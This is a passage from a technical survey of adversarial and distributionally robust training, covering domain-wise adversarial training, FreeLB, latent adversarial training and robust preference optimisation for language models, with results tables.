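A least-squares classifier weights each feature in proportion to its average signal. The perturbation therefore shifts weight towards the core feature in the first and third rows, and towards the spurious feature in the second. An $\ell_2$ perturbation instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. If both features have equal noise around their means, then by the same calculation the core feature always loses a larger share of its signal, because that signal is more consistent and the first classifier gives the feature more weight relative to its size.

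Wang, Pan and Wang tested only linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. There, training that perturbs the data at every step gave much the same pattern as the two-stage version. The theoretical results use a radius of only 0.01, compared with means between 0.5 and 3, so they mostly show the direction in which small perturbations push a classifier. The mixed $\ell_\infty$ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are compatible with this account. But Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure the separability of a bird and its background in a real network. Developers therefore cannot yet use these conditions to decide whether adversarial training is safe.

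### One perturbation per source domain

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a different form of adversarial training can reduce reliance on spurious features. Their method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), finds one perturbation for each source domain and adds it to every image in that domain. Wang and colleagues (2022) also use shared perturbations, but Xin's group connects them to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain.

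For a small radius, ordinary adversarial training and DAT each add a penalty to the average loss in a domain:

$$\text{ordinary: } \; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\| \qquad\qquad \text{DAT: } \; \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|$$

Suppose two images have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The average length is 3.16, but the average gradient is (0, 1), with length 1. DAT penalises only the part of the gradients that the images share, which Xin and colleagues expect to come from a common background.

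The usual practical version of IRM also penalises an average gradient for each domain, but it takes the gradient with respect to a number that multiplies the model's output. Xin and colleagues show that IRM's penalty is the square of a reweighted version of DAT's, in which each image's gradient is multiplied by the image. The reweighting can make a large difference. For example, if two inputs are opposites and have the same gradient, their contributions cancel in IRM's penalty but add up in DAT's (leaving aside a term for the network's biases). The two penalties match closely only in the extreme case where each domain contains a single image and the perturbation is a multiple of that image. The link is a reason to try DAT, but it does not show that DAT learns invariant features.

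The next table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on several source domains. The shift comes mainly from spurious correlations in the first two datasets and from new appearances in the other two. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations.

| Training method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
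| Separate perturbation for each image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 56.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 41.2 |
| One perturbation for all domains | 58.7 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| DAT | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |

The three older kinds of perturbation all do worse than standard training on NICO. DAT improves on standard training by 0.5 points there, but its results vary by 1.7 points between runs. Its only large gain is on Colored MNIST, and that depends on choosing the settings with data from the target domain. When Xin and colleagues chose the settings with source data instead, DAT averaged 52.1% and standard training 52.0%. In the domain where the association between colour and label is reversed, DAT then scored 10.2%, so it was still predicting from colour almost every time. With settings chosen on target data, it scored 47.5% there,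 which is still below chance for two labels.

Xin and colleagues also trained on the version of ImageNet-9 whose backgrounds match the class, and tested on random backgrounds. DAT scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%. A more direct remedy is to break the correlation between background and class in the training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the original pictures. The two experiments used different networks and training sets, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Swapping backgrounds also requires an outline of each object and the knowledge that the background is the spurious feature.

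DAT needs training images from several source domains, each labeled with its domain. On Colored MNIST, its gain over standard training nearly vanishes when all domains share one perturbation. Combining the predictions of models trained separately on each domain doesn't restore the gain. With a single source domain, DAT becomes training against one shared perturbation, and it scored 46.0% on Colored MNIST compared with 45.8% for standard training. On NICO, it scored 64.4% compared with 63.2%, a difference smaller than the 2.9-point variation for standard training.

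Methods that start from a single source also lack evidence that a correlation is unstable. If colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in the only available domain, colour looks like a useful feature. A second domain where they agree in 80% of the images would show that the association varies. Perturbing images from the first domain cannot show this, because each perturbed copy keeps its label and a small perturbation leaves its colour recognisable.

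## Can text be perturbed in the same way?

Gradient ascent can brighten a pixel slightly, but it cannot make similarly small changes to text, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The loss is differentiable with respect to these numbers, so gradient ascent can adjust them to increase the loss. However, the adjusted numbers almost never match the embedding of another token, so they do not correspond to any sentence.

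Rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest word does not help much. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "fine" and "bad" are (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, −0.2). After a step of 0.1 from "good", the nearest word is still "good". A search that goes far enough to reach another word may well reach "bad" (0.41 away) before "fine" (0.57 away). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but opposites often lie close together there too, because they occur in similar sentences.

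### Moving the vectors or changing the words

One workaround is to train directly on the perturbed embeddings, even though they don't correspond to any text a person could type. This assumes that a small enough perturbation preserves the meaning. The other is to replace words with synonyms, or rewrite whole sentences, and search for the version with the highest loss. This produces real text but assumes that the replacements mean the same thing in context. For example, "inexpensive" can replace "cheap" in a description of a hotel room but not in a description of a joke.

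Searching over words is also slow. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible synonyms, there are about 3.7 quadrillion versions. The gradient gives a shortcut, since replacing embedding $e$ with $e'$ changes the loss by roughly $(e'-e)^\top\nabla_e L$. But this estimate is reliable only when the embedding changes slightly, and replacing a word changes it a lot.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturb the embeddings instead of the text. They cite earlier work in which training on replaced words and characters made models more robust, but argue that without human checks it is unclear how to make replacements that keep the label correct. They also describe their search as strictly stronger than a search over text because it can make changes that no text can, though this is doubtful at a small radius. One of their robustness checks used a radius of 1% of the length of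 all the sentence's embeddings taken together. In a sentence with 20 embeddings of equal length, replacing one with another of the same length at right angles to it is a move about 30 times as large as that radius.

### FreeLB step by step

FreeLB adapts projected gradient descent to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models such as BERT. With $K$ passes per batch, it works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings $X$ of a batch of sentences and add a small random perturbation $\delta$.
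2. Run the model on $X+\delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move $\delta$ uphill by a fixed distance, and bring it back to the permitted radius if it has gone too far.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the total.

Ordinary adversarial training discards the weight gradients from the intermediate perturbations and learns only from the last one. FreeLB uses them all, which adds almost no computation because the same backward pass produces the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. FreeLB still takes about $K$ times as much computation as standard training. With $K=3$, the model learns from the random starting point and from the perturbations after one and two steps, so a third of the training signal comes from random noise.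 The main comparisons do not include training with random noise alone, which had worked about as well as worst-case perturbations on corrupted images.

Zhu and colleagues also had to account for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If different parts are off in each round, the search tries to increase the loss of a different network each time. Keeping the same parts off for all $K$ rounds raised the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 69.31 to 71.12. Fine-tuning without perturbations scored 67.57.

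On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. It also raised accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions from 64.44% to 65.36%. Even small gains are notable because adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. The gains may come from regularisation, since a large model can overfit a small dataset during fine-tuning. RoBERTa gained 3.6 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, but only 0.4 on a task with 364,000, though the larger task also left less room for improvement.

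These are nearly all ordinary test sets. One exception is the part of GLUE's MNLI task that uses kinds of writing absent from the training data. With FreeLB, BERT's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.6% on that part and from 84.6% to 85.7% on familiar kinds of writing. FreeLB therefore made the model slightly better at the task in general but barely changed the gap between familiar and new writing.

Models that were less sensitive to perturbations were not always more accurate. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, Zhu and colleagues measured how far a worst-case perturbation could raise the loss. Training with FreeLB cut the median rise by almost two thirds, but accuracy was 91.17%, compared with 91.67% for the model trained without perturbations.

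*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that a successor called FreeLB++ widened the search because the original radius was so narrow. The computation required remains an obstacle. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical-reasoning competition, found that a system with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as one with a penalty on inconsistent predictions, which takes less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

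### Perturbing hidden activations

*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the model further in. If $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations after layer $l$, and $f_{>l}$ is the rest of the network, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{>l}(h_l(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Perturbing the embeddings is the special case in which $\delta$ enters before the first layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes perturbing activations to address failures that developers have not anticipated. For example, a model might behave badly after a rare phrase that no tester would think to write. If the phrase works by pushing the activations into a certain state, a search over activations might find that state without the phrase. This assumes that the state lies within the search radius, much as the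 Wasserstein approach assumes that the target domain lies inside the Wasserstein set. The search can also find states that no text would produce, and training against them may waste some of the model's capacity.

Evidence for this hope is mostly indirect. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, note that latent adversarial training has been widely used against jailbreaks, poisoned data and harmful fine-tuning. People already know how to produce all of these failures. A more informative test withholds a known failure from training and checks whether training still makes it rarer, though this covers only failures that someone could describe.

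Fu and Barez apply the idea to the more everyday problem of a model answering a question well but a reworded version badly. Their benchmark has 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases. For one Llama model, the paraphrase the model answered worst tended to have hidden activations unusually far from those of the original request. This distance correlated modestly with the drop in answer quality, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

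Latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP) looks for the largest perturbation that changes the loss on the correct answer by no more than a small amount, then trains the model with that perturbation applied. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the text's meaning. Because this limit makes LAP look for inputs that are far from the original but still easy for the model, it is not a worst-case method in the usual sense.

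The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. "Worst" counts only the least successful wording of each request.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Consistency across paraphrases | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
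| Latent adversarial training | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

Both latent methods improve the worst case, but so does training on paraphrases, and for each model a paraphrase method has the best worst-case score. LAP's advantage is that it improves the worst case without lowering the average. All the worst-case gains are tiny. With 100 requests, LAP's gain on Llama is about half a win. In a separate experiment with the same model and benchmark, LAP's worst-case score was 4.98, so the settings or the run can matter more than the method. Latent adversarial training also reduced Llama's accuracy on easy science questions from 80.30% to 62.84%, a loss that LAP avoided.

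### When users want something else

Developers also fine-tune language models on people's preferences, which may differ from those of the people who later use the model. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares distributionally robust DPO to robust control, except that the shift is in the preference data instead of the physics.

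Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, built two versions. WDPO uses a Wasserstein set. It avoids the search by adding a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input, an approximation justified only for a radius that shrinks as the dataset grows. KLDPO uses a KL set, which here means giving more weight to pairs with a high loss:

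$$w_i \propto \exp(L_i/\tau)$$

With losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%.

Xu and colleagues imitated a change of users by training a small model on artificial preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifting the test preferences towards anger. DPO's performance deteriorated, while both robust versions stayed roughly level. They also trained larger models on scores from a reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 55% with DPO, 62% with WDPO and 74% with KLDPO. They did not run WDPO on the 8-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computation. On that model, KLDPO raised the IFEval score from 62% to as much as 75%, but lowered the score on a multistep reasoning test from 44% to 36% or less.

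Reweighting existing examples thus did better than guarding against new ones. The DPO baseline may also have been weak, since *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reports 75.4% on IFEval for plain DPO with the same 8-billion-parameter model. The two groups used different training data and may have scored the test differently.

Jian and Yang's method combines three kinds of protection:

- It gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss.
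- It perturbs the embeddings of each prompt by gradient ascent with a Wasserstein penalty, as Sinha and colleagues did with images, and leaves the responses alone.
- It allows for a share $\rho$ of the preferences being reversed.

The last part has an exact solution. Reversing a preference changes the loss from $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ to $\ln(1+e^{m})$, a rise of exactly $m$, so the worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0)$. The plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, but with $\rho=0.05$ the worst-case loss is lowest at $m=\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$ and rises beyond that.

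The method was tested on short emotional texts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms imitated new phrasing, and changing the mix of two artificial reward functions imitated new users. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, on average and for the worst of six groups found by a clustering algorithm.

| Training method | No shift, average | No shift, worst | Synonyms, average | Synonyms, worst | New preferences, average | New preferences, worst |
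|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 83.17 | 76.98 | 82.93 | 78.16 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 85.08 | 82.20 | 84.01 | 81.46 |
| Perturbed prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 84.69 | 81.05 | 85.02 | 83.03 |
| Reversed preferences only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 84.30 | 79.75 | 83.28 | 79.99 |
| All three protections | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.47 | 82.56 | 85.44 | 82.34 |

Perturbing prompts improved worst-group accuracy by 4 points when words were replaced with synonyms, but by 6 points when there was no shift. It also protected against changed preferences better than the component designed for that purpose. The perturbations therefore seem to act as a general regulariser rather than a stand-in for new phrasing. There was less to gain on Llama-3.2-1B, where plain DPO ranked 87.81% of the pairs correctly under synonym replacement and WDPO ranked 87.78% correctly.

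The same pattern appears in a method that only reweights. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, cut each response into stretches at points where the model was unsure, and trained on the mean loss of the stretches plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 73.2% to 78.7%. With a changed prompt format, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.5%. On the same problems in Spanish, it rose only from 66.0% to 66.8%, so the gap between English and Spanish grew. Each result comes from a single training run.

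*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses reweighting to choose the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It reports a gain of about 25 points under domain shift, but that figure comes from a single debugging task.

### How far do the image results carry over?

Fine-tuned language models do not show the usual loss of ordinary accuracy from worst-case training, at least at the small radii that FreeLB uses. As with images, the choice of what to vary seems to matter at least as much as the search for the worst case, since training on paraphrases and reweighting hard examples are both competitive with perturbing vectors. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for images, where researchers compared random and worst-case versions of the same change. A similar test for text would train one model on random perturbations of the embeddings and another on worst-case perturbations of the same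 size.

Few studies test on real changes of domain. Yi and colleagues' small gains on new kinds of text are still among the more direct results, and the recent preference studies rely on synonym swaps, clusters and artificial reward functions instead of different groups of people. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the shifts in earlier language research were commonly too easy, and introduced a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks with harder shifts. None of the preference-learning papers above reports results on that benchmark.

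The experiments above use models with at most 13 billion parameters, and any gains may shrink in larger models, which may need less help from perturbations. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) study a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They prove that the Wasserstein shift it can tolerate grows at least with the square root of its capacity, so quadrupling the capacity would double the guaranteed shift. Tests on 21 real models gave only qualitative support.

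Perturbing text has largely not been tested on domains where a correlation from the training data no longer holds. Small perturbations of the embeddings probably have the same weakness as small changes to coloured digits. If "not" usually accompanies the label "contradiction" in the training data, the perturbed copies will repeat that correlation.
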